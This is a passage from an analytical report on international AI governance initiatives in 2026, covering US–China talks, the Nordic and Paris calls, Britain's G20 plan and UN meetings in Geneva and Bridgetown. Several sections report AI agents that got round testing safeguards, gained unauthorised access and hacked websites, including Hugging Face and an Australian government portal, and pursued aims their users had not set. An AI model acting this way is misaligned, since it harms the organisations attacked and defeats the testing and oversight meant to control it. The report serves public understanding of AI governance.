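**The scope of "safety".** The limits here are clearer because Trump said publicly that he would not slow American development or open it up to China. Beijing does not seem to have wanted a slowdown either. Stan reports that it described an AI industry proposal to slow down as fearmongering, and Kimmel cites an article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Anything that restrained the two countries' own developers was therefore excluded before the talks began, although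 no document records this. The remaining subjects were accidents, misuse by others and human control of weapons, and the governments announced something on each.

None of this evidence about conditions comes from unnamed sources. Reuters' July report relied on them, but it was about the date of the talks.

### Who was not in the room

The talks were bilateral, so every other government was absent, with the partial exception of Russia. President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, and said afterwards that all three broadly agreed on the need to watch certain uses of AI to prevent security threats. The meeting's only formal result was an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. The other APEC leaders were in Shenzhen for the wider summit but had no part in the US–China talks on AI.

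Huang and Tim Cook of Apple travelled to Beijing in May, and the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the state dinner in September. The dinner gave executives access to the leaders but not a seat in the negotiations. Kimmel's proposal for written comments would have given researchers and smaller companies a more modest way to contribute.

There is little sign that either side consulted other states on AI. Trump met allies in Manila just before Shenzhen, but the result KJZZ reports is a trade agreement with Thailand. China had its 28 new AI partners, but Asia Times does not suggest that it asked them what to raise with Washington. Guo had said in May that cooperation between the two powers should serve the "common welfare of the international community", but he offered other states no role in it.

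The incident channel shows why this matters to them. One of the websites that OpenAI's agents hacked was an Australian government data portal. The September agreement would let Washington and Beijing discuss such an incident through the channel, but Australia is not part of it, and the agreement does not oblige either power to warn a third country.

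## Two open calls in autumn 2026: Finland and Norway, then Paris

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026, two days before Xi Jinping arrived in the United States. World leaders were in the city for the General Assembly, so the sponsors had an audience without holding a summit. On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video, and the meeting ended with a similar text, the Paris Call for AI Security. Both were open calls, which no government could veto.

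### What Finland and Norway asked for

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has fewer than 300 words and makes demands on three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
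- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, whereas the signatories asked UN members only to explore the idea of a new body. Hindustan Times noted that they also left the thresholds undefined. The institution's basic task was open to misreading too. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reprinted a news agency summary in which the institution would summon states that crossed the limits, but the call's wording is closer to describing an emergency meeting than a disciplinary hearing.

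The demand for mandatory testing is directed at companies. They can adopt tests voluntarily, but only a government can make them mandatory, and none of the signatories promised in the call to pass a law doing so. The demands on governments apply to the signatories too, but have no deadline.

In the call, the leaders refer to unnamed AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* linked this passage to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software repository Hugging Face, and to disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing.

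Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from within the AI companies. Several company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had called that month for slower development. Stubb said governments could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best way forward. Their call therefore did not go as far as what some of the developers had proposed for themselves.

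### From 20 states to 32

Press reports counted the first signatories differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. However, two of the 22 names on the list of 21 September are Finland's president and prime minister, so the list covers 20 states. By November the number had reached 32.

More than half of the first 20 signatories were European. Kenya and South Africa were the only African states, and none came from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian signatory, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates had also signed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country wanted to use AI, but that effective safeguards would require international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders. He added that governments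 still had to find practical ways to involve more countries.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, six of the most important AI powers, did not sign. The call does not explain why, and their reasons probably differed. In New York the following day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The proposed institution was probably enough to rule out an American signature.

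Britain and France had less obvious reason to object to the content. Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced his own plan the day after the launch. Both may have preferred leading an initiative to joining one. China's absence is harder to explain, since Xi had himself proposed a global governance initiative. China may not have wanted to sign a text written by others just before Xi's talks with Trump.

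António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. His support gave the idea some standing at the UN, but he cannot create such a body without the member states.

### "What does an appeal change?"

Critics said the call asked for too little and would take too long to act on. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported his view that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the European Union and the US government could already hold developers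 liable under European legislation and laws against hacking. He thought prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls made at the UN that week but also wanted measures that each country could take immediately. He listed licences for AI systems before development and before release, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. He also wanted countries to bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets.

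The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, the country's digitalisation minister, what an appeal changes. He partly conceded the objection, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had, because a few companies in a few countries do the most advanced research.

This is a good answer for Norway, which has no frontier developer to regulate and only a small market to withhold. It is less convincing for the European Commission, which also signed and can enforce EU law on any company that sells in the EU. But signing the call did not prevent the Commission from enforcing that law. Spielkamp's objection would be much stronger if governments had put off enforcement while waiting for a global agreement.

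### Macron's meeting of 9 November

The French initiative began earlier than the Nordic one. The French presidency presented the Paris meeting as a continuation of contacts between political leaders and AI company heads at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Those contacts took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot have started the French effort, although it made the subject more urgent. The June contacts may not have produced any of the wording that people signed in November.

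Macron invited governments, companies and experts. The leaders of eight other countries took part, several of them by video. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also joined by video, cash.ch reported. The UN and the OECD sent representatives. Executives from seven companies attended, including Altman, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and people from civil society also attended. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU makes the common rules for its members.

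Far fewer governments signed than attended. The table shows signatures as of 10 November, the day after the meeting, but the Paris Call remained open for others to sign.

| Government | Took part on 9 November | Signed the Paris Call by 10 November | First signatory of the September call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
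| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Host | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| Sierra Leone | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Treasury secretary | No | No |
| European Commission | No | No | Yes |
| China | Not on the published list | No | No |

Apart from France, every state that signed in Paris had already signed in September. Macron therefore gained no other new government at first, and his main addition was the companies. In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), he wrote that "we secured commitments from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Only six of the ten governments in the meeting signed the text, though everyone may have agreed on these priorities in conversation.

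The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. That may explain why Japan attended without signing, though she did not give this as the reason.

### The commitments in the Paris Call

The Paris text is more detailed than the September one and assigns tasks to its signatories. According to ABC Color's account of the French communiqué, the tasks fall to the following groups.

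| Who | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers | A common framework for assessing and managing risks, building on an existing international network for the evaluation of advanced AI |
| All signatories | Publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format and a shared public repository; better early warning and reporting of serious incidents; a study of a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation |
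| Developers | Public information on the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models; access for qualified independent experts; a means of shutting models down; stronger internal oversight |
| Governments | Secure channels for whistleblowers; clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders |

The assessments are to focus on loss of control and on malicious use, particularly for cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. France's February 2025 summit statement had mentioned none of these dangers. Macron had returned to the kind of dangers discussed at Bletchley, but with fewer governments.

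Some of these promises are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a public repository contains a company's results, and outside experts can say whether a developer let them in. However, companies can decide which results are too sensitive to publish, unless the common framework specifies this. Other promises, such as the one to study a cooperation mechanism, are much looser. The lack of a timetable and sanctions matters most for these, because a signatory can say indefinitely that the work is under way.

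The French presidency claimed that the declaration was the first to unite AI companies' commitments in support of a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, because companies had made safety commitments at the Seoul summit and had joined governments in a testing plan at Bletchley. The Paris Call is more unusual in giving duties to governments as well as developers, so each group can publicly hold the other to its duties.

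### Speed, at the price of the absent

An open call can be very quick. If Støre was referring to the public warnings of September, he and Stubb turned them into a text with 22 signatories in under two weeks. They may well have started earlier, but even then the process was much shorter than the ten weeks of negotiation before the 2025 Paris summit.

The sponsors could also write about serious risks, human control and international verification because, unlike the drafters of the New Delhi declaration, they did not have to satisfy Washington. Smaller states such as Finland and Norway wrote the text themselves, whereas at a summit they would have commented on a host's draft. The states that joined later had no such influence over the text.

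The loss is that the governments with authority over most frontier developers remain uncommitted. More signatures add diplomatic weight but do not change this, unless the new signatories use access to their markets as leverage, as Aguirre suggested. The call can still influence the absent governments indirectly by keeping the proposed institution under discussion.

Macron partly addressed this by asking the companies to sign for themselves. Libnanews names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the seven that took part and reports that they signed. Three of those four are American and none is Chinese. The American companies thus accepted outside evaluation in a text that their own government had not joined. Stubb welcomed the presence of business leaders in the discussion. But the arrangement depends on each company's continued goodwill, and competitors may decline to join.

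### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham chose the slower course. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 presidency" in 2027 and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as reported in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. All six powers missing from Finland and Norway's September call belong to the G20, so an agreement there would include them, but any of them could also delay it.

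He presented Britain as an "honest broker" and proposed copying a method from the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). During that crisis, the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country implemented for itself. The comparison is encouraging for procedure, since small groups can settle details that a full summit cannot. But in 2008 the members were trying to stop losses that were already hitting their economies, whereas Washington now sees its lead in AI as an advantage to protect.

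Britain treated its plan as compatible with the Nordic one. On 12 November, Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two governments would look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums, on technical standards and in supporting other countries' capacity. Their institutes would share methods for testing AI. The statement creates no legal obligations, but it shows that a government can cooperate with a call's sponsor without signing the call.

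The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which G20 leaders would agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported. Three of its four principles resemble the demands in the two open calls:

- humans should be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong
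- developers should disclose risks and report incidents
- independent experts should check how well companies manage the risks

Reports differ on the fourth. IBTimes UK gives it as ensuring that AI benefits the public, while EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists safeguards against misuse. EconoTimes also stresses that the compact is a proposal and that Burnham is still seeking support for it. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, which would give officials almost a year to negotiate over them.

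Burnham also had a domestic reason for urgency: he told the committee there was evidence of AI assistance in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also cited a letter from the institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. The summit will take place fourteen months after he first announced the plan.

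Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the British government had nevertheless decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Spielkamp's warning about lost years applies more to this decision than to the Nordic call he was criticising, because Britain is delaying part of its own regulation while it seeks agreement with other governments.

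Two days later the Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the compact. Enikos called the plan a "coalition of the willing" in its headline. If Burnham has to settle for such a coalition, the result would be close to another open call.

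## Two United Nations meetings in 2026: the Global Dialogue and Bridgetown

Unlike the sponsors of an open call, the United Nations can offer all 193 of its members a seat, but it can rarely get them to agree on a text. At two of its meetings on AI in 2026, it did not ask governments to negotiate one. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all members. The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN organised with the government of Barbados on 23 November, was much smaller.

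### The mandate and agenda of the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in 2025 through resolution 79/325. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes it as the first universal forum on AI governance with a mandate from the Assembly. The mandate is modest and does not require participants to decide anything. According to the UN's summary of the resolution for the closing session (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*), governments and others discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on governance. The Assembly also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose annual report goes to the Dialogue (UN Geneva, 2025).

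In UN practice, the president of the General Assembly usually names the chairs of such a process and pairs a developing country with a developed one. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the Dialogue. Two smaller states, neither of which develops frontier AI, were thus responsible for summarising the discussion, a job that a much larger host had done at the other meetings.

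The organisers began consulting governments, companies, academics and civil society in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to a UN press release (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. India's decision to begin its declaration with access to AI resources therefore reflected a priority that other governments shared. Most UN members have little AI industry, and a forum that gives them equal seats will tend to spend much of its time on how they can develop their own.

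The final themes covered both concerns. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) lists them as AI's opportunities and implications, the gap in AI access between countries, international cooperation on governance, and human oversight to keep systems safe.

Some outside experts had hoped for a more concrete result. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that the Dialogue work towards a global roadmap. In one annex, the scientific panel and national regulators would have jointly set out a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. This would have given every UN member a part in the subject that Britain had reserved for a small group on the second day at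 Bletchley.

### Two days of statements

According to EJIL: Talk!, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the Global Dialogue. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening session that AI was an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, summarised his priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Guterres also announced a pledge on child safety. In a speech quoted in 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, he pointed out that governments require medicines and toys to be tested before children receive them.

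The scientific panel had warned in a preliminary report a week earlier that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the safety report begun at Bletchley, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates through an independent review. They serve in a personal capacity, unlike the government nominees who advise on the safety report.

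In the thematic discussions, panels of experts spoke first, followed by states and other participants who had registered in advance. The organisers meant these exchanges to produce possible priority actions for the co-chairs' summary, according to United Nations guidance on the format. The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted just under three hours (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*), long enough for many governments to state a position but not to negotiate. As the Dialogue began, GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

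Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) nevertheless reported that the Dialogue itself had "called for" such a system. This is better read as describing what many speakers wanted than as reporting a collective decision, since even the co-chairs' summary is only a host's statement.

The national statements show why a common text would have been difficult to agree on. EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay grounded their approach in human rights law. Participants offered few ideas about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace or security. They agreed most on universal access to the technology and on helping governments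 control how people use it. EJIL: Talk! described commitments as most likely on this subject, which is plausible because states can provide money and training without first agreeing on human rights.

Two months later, Finlay (2026) argued in the Fortune article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for addressing AI's risks already existed. If so, the Dialogue had shown how far governments were from adopting it together.

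At the AI for Good summit, a separate UN event in Geneva that week, someone asked Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

At the same event, the UN created a much more exclusive body, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has just over 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Small states that had just gained a seat at the Dialogue had no right to one on the commission. It has no members from civil society or universities, and academics and campaigners protested in an open letter. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and has no regulatory powers, so it does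 not replace the Dialogue.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present a fuller report. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. A regular meeting serves smaller states better than the summit series, whose next host can leave them out.

### Guterres's figure of 111 newcomers

In a later conversation with the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, at Bridgetown, Guterres claimed that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, repeated the claim without explaining how the countries were counted.

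The claim that 111 of the UN's 193 members had never discussed AI cannot be literally true, because it would mean that at most 82 had. Free Malaysia Today reported that 86 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration by the day of its release in February, and the list later reached 90. Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye are not on that list, but each had signed a declaration at an earlier summit.

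The UN's own meetings also contradict the claim. In May 2025, member states spoke about misinformation, AI's environmental impact and unequal access to computing power at a special meeting of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025). That December, the General Assembly completed a review of digital policy in which members pledged stronger safeguards for AI (Mishra, 2025, *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards*).

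Guterres may have meant that 111 countries belonged to none of a particular set of AI initiatives. He may have left out that qualification in conversation, or the report may have omitted it. The figure would then be a reasonable measure of how many governments the more exclusive forums had left out. But it would count only attendance, so a country that read out a prepared statement in Geneva would count as much as one whose proposal reached the co-chairs' summary.

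### The Security Council in September

When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the United States objected to new global governance structures and China objected to exclusive groups.

The American position allowed some international cooperation. In February, on the day Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration promising "a global approach to AI" that would be friendly to entrepreneurs, according to Free Malaysia Today. Washington objected to international bodies that might acquire authority over AI. China, which Britain had left out of the testing agreement at Bletchley and the leaders' session at Seoul, was concerned with membership.

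Together, these objections leave little room for an institution that could examine frontier models. The United States would object if all UN members gave the task to a new agency, and China would object if a few countries with the necessary expertise did it without including China. Both can more easily tolerate a forum like the Dialogue because it is universal and has no powers, although Kratsios had criticised even the Dialogue before it met. The title of Brookings' July briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that the two countries had been moving apart for some time.

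### Preparing the Bridgetown summit

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that the Bridgetown summit was a response to growing concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and pursued aims their users had not given them. He also pointed out that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The figures show how quickly interest had grown, though they don't measure how many countries wanted a summit.

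Barbados was a fitting co-host because it is affected by AI models that other countries develop. It had not signed any of the earlier summit declarations. Mottley said small states "often do not have the opportunity to share perspective" on rules that affect them. She was already well known abroad for the Bridgetown Initiative, her campaign to change how international lenders treat countries exposed to climate disasters. The arrangement also had a practical advantage because the UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reported. Co-hosting with the UN made it easier for Barbados to attract ministers and company executives.

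Preparations for the Bridgetown summit were probably short. *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (Nationnews, 2026), a Barbadian press report, is dated 31 October, about three weeks before the summit. Governments may have known earlier, but the September speeches that Gill cited came only two months before it. Ten weeks of negotiation before the Paris summit had not been enough to win the support of the United States and Britain.

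The organisers decided in advance not to seek a negotiated outcome. They expected calls to action and pledges instead, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News preview. Gill said of the framework that Guterres would propose, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build national arrangements for AI safety. The closing text would be a host's statement, so a missing American signature could not become the main news, as it had in Paris.

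They also kept military uses of AI off the programme. Neither host gave a public reason, but other talks already dealt with the subject, and it could have made the major powers less willing to attend. Guterres still raised the subject in his conversation with Mottley, calling it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill and repeating his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. He said that two countries and a limited number of companies could turn AI into a weapon. Shortly before the summit, governments extended their Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons only until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

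### Who took part

In its preview, the UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua after the summit, put the number at more than 250 delegates from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The higher figure may include more of the people who joined online. Even 250 places would have been too few for every UN member to send a delegation alongside the executives and scientists, so Bridgetown, unlike the Dialogue, was not a universal meeting.

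According to the preview, a senior diplomat would represent the United States, and Chinese experts were also expected. It gave no names, and it is unclear who came from either country or what authority they had to speak. If the preview was accurate, the United States was represented at a lower level than in New Delhi, where Kratsios had led its delegation, and China may have been too, since it had sent a vice minister there. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen four days before the Bridgetown meeting.

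Ministers from Norway and Finland, the countries behind the September call, were on the list of expected participants. Lulu Ranne, the Finnish transport and communications minister, said afterwards that the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, who presented the country's Arabic language models at a roundtable.

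President Macron and Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke by video. Macron promoted his Paris Call and argued that AI companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. Smith said AI was sometimes "moving faster than the speed of safety" but also wanted it to spread faster, especially in developing countries. Those two points are hard to reconcile unless testing spreads too, and Microsoft would profit from faster adoption.

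### The hosts' call

Guterres and Mottley ended the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to allAfrica, its main proposal is a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with six elements:

- safety measures that countries hold in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- a minimum level of transparency
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies
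- help for every country to apply the other five

Berliner Zeitung adds that governments would report serious incidents across borders. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres also wanted countries to learn from near misses. The US–China incident channel would connect only two governments.

Reports differ on how much the hosts asked for. allAfrica quoted them as calling on member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. Xinhua and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that Guterres urged member states to develop it within a year. The two are compatible if the discussions begin soon, but a government that wants to delay can say it has answered the call by attending a first meeting.

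A year is a short time for a subject on which UN members have such different priorities. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to press members. Berliner Zeitung found it unclear which governments would formally support the call and saw no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

The framework would let governments keep control of their own rules, which is a sensible way to reduce American objections. In his opening speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology so that national systems could work together, according to WAM (2026). Independent oversight will be harder to arrange without a new body. Existing safety institutes could evaluate models, but few smaller states have one, and the rest would have to trust another country's institute.

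Guterres argued more broadly that AI is causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. He admitted that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped to deal with this. He still thought the UN should lead the response because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. Universal membership gives the UN a claim to speak for countries that the summits left out, but no power over the companies. The companies answer to national governments, and the governments with the most authority over them had promised nothing at Bridgetown.

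### Money and the capacity to respond

The sixth element, support for putting the framework into practice, matters most to poorer countries. Gill cited the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. These teams deal with cyberattacks and similar emergencies. The totals exaggerate the gap somewhat because the World Bank lists more than three times as many high-income economies as low-income ones, but high-income countries still have more than twenty times as many teams per country. The World Bank classes Barbados, the host, as high-income, so the low-income figure describes considerably poorer states.

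Without such teams, a government may not know that an AI system has attacked it, and then cannot report the attack. If a framework were set up for every country to share warnings, most would come from rich countries until poorer countries had such teams too.

Language is another gap, and a summit devoted to frontier models could easily miss it. The day before the summit, the scientific panel published a brief encouraging countries to test AI systems in their own languages. Models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in a range of languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. More than 1,000 of these languages already have the foundations needed to catch up, according to Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria. These language gaps support Gill's argument that not all risks arise at the frontier, since a developer that has tested a model thoroughly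 in English may still know little about how it behaves in Barbados.

Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' call names no donors. He had announced the same target at the New Delhi summit nine months earlier, describing it as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). That comparison holds only for the very largest companies, though it makes the sum look affordable. The target is more than seven times what France and its partners put into Current AI at the Paris summit. The lack of a named donor after nine months suggests that the obstacle is willingness to pay, which another appeal does little to change.

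Participants also suggested that governments, companies and foundations pay for regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. Countries in a region would share the chips, giving them a basic level of computing power. The idea suits the Caribbean, where few states could justify a large data centre of their own, but it was only a proposal in November. The UN's capacity-building network already had 27 centres of excellence in five regions.

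### What Mottley asked for

Mottley connected safety with access. She argued that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems, 谭 reported. She also made two demands beyond the usual requests for money and training.

In answer to a question during the conversation with Guterres, she said a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. The scenario was realistic, since OpenAI's agents had already hacked an Australian government website. But a Barbadian court would find it hard to collect damages from a company with no assets on the island without help from courts in the company's home country or an agreement between governments on liability. Signatories of the Paris Call had promised clearer liability for cross-border harm, but the United States had not signed it.

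The second question was whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She again said yes, and called the buyer's ability to end the service "a condition of the sale". This demand is easier to meet because a government can write it into a purchasing contract. A careful contract would also have to deal with the opposite concern, which Arthur Mensch raised in New Delhi, that a foreign supplier might withdraw a service.

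However, a right to switch off purchased systems would not protect the bank in the first example. An agent that attacks the bank from abroad may belong to someone with no contract in Barbados, who would still have access after the government cut off its own. The developer or the government of the country where the system runs would have to stop the agent.

Mottley's bargaining power is also limited. A supplier might decline to sell to a country of fewer than 300,000 people if it disliked the terms. Caribbean governments could improve their position by buying together and insisting on the same clause. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on safety principles would also help, but mainly if governments with large markets adopted it. Mottley conceded that "the horse has already bolted". In her view, the concentration of power would continue unless governments were prepared to pass laws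 and set rules.

### What the small host gained

| Subject | Who raised it at Bridgetown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing and independent evaluation | Guterres, in the framework proposal | In the hosts' call, for member states to discuss |
| Capacity fund of about $3 billion | Guterres | No named donors |
| Shared regional computing power | Participants | A proposal |
| Company liability for attacks | Mottley | Not among the framework's six elements |
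| Right to switch off purchased systems | Mottley | Not among the framework's six elements |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Guterres | Outside the programme |

Barbados had considerable influence over the discussion. The programme had a separate roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and Mottley's questions about a hacked bank and a government's right to end a service made the summit's discussion more concrete than most earlier declarations. Because there was no negotiated outcome to protect, the hosts could also recommend independent oversight of advanced models, which the New Delhi declaration does not mention.

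It is surprising that Mottley's two demands are not among the framework's six elements, since she and Guterres could have included them without any other government's permission. They may have thought that specific duties for companies would put off governments whose support they wanted, or the elements may have been ready before she spoke. The phrase "clear safeguards and standards" is broad enough to cover a right to switch systems off, but liability would be harder to fit under it.

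Barbados could not secure money, a commitment from the United States or China, or any power over the developers, and no small host could have obtained these by drafting a better text. Barbados might have won a more limited result, such as a promise by a group of Caribbean governments to put the same switch-off clause in their contracts. They could have done this without American or Chinese approval, but it would have taken more time to prepare than the Bridgetown meeting appears to have had.

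Guterres gave member states one year, until 23 November 2027, to develop the framework. Four days later, the leaders of the G20, which does not include Barbados, are due to meet in Manchester to consider Britain's own principles for AI.

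## Geneva 2027: an agenda still being argued over

Ministers are due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, five months before the G20 leaders meet in Manchester, for the fifth summit in the series that began at Bletchley. By early December 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, had settled on two priorities, a motto, a budget and a person in charge. It was less clear how much of the summit would deal with the extreme risks of frontier AI, and members of parliament were pressing for these to be the main subject.

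### How Switzerland won the summit

Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, told other governments at Bletchley and again in Paris that Switzerland was interested in hosting. By custom, the previous, current and next hosts confer, and the current host has a say in who follows it, according to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). These internal papers, written in 2025 by the departments for communications and foreign affairs, became public under the Swiss transparency law.

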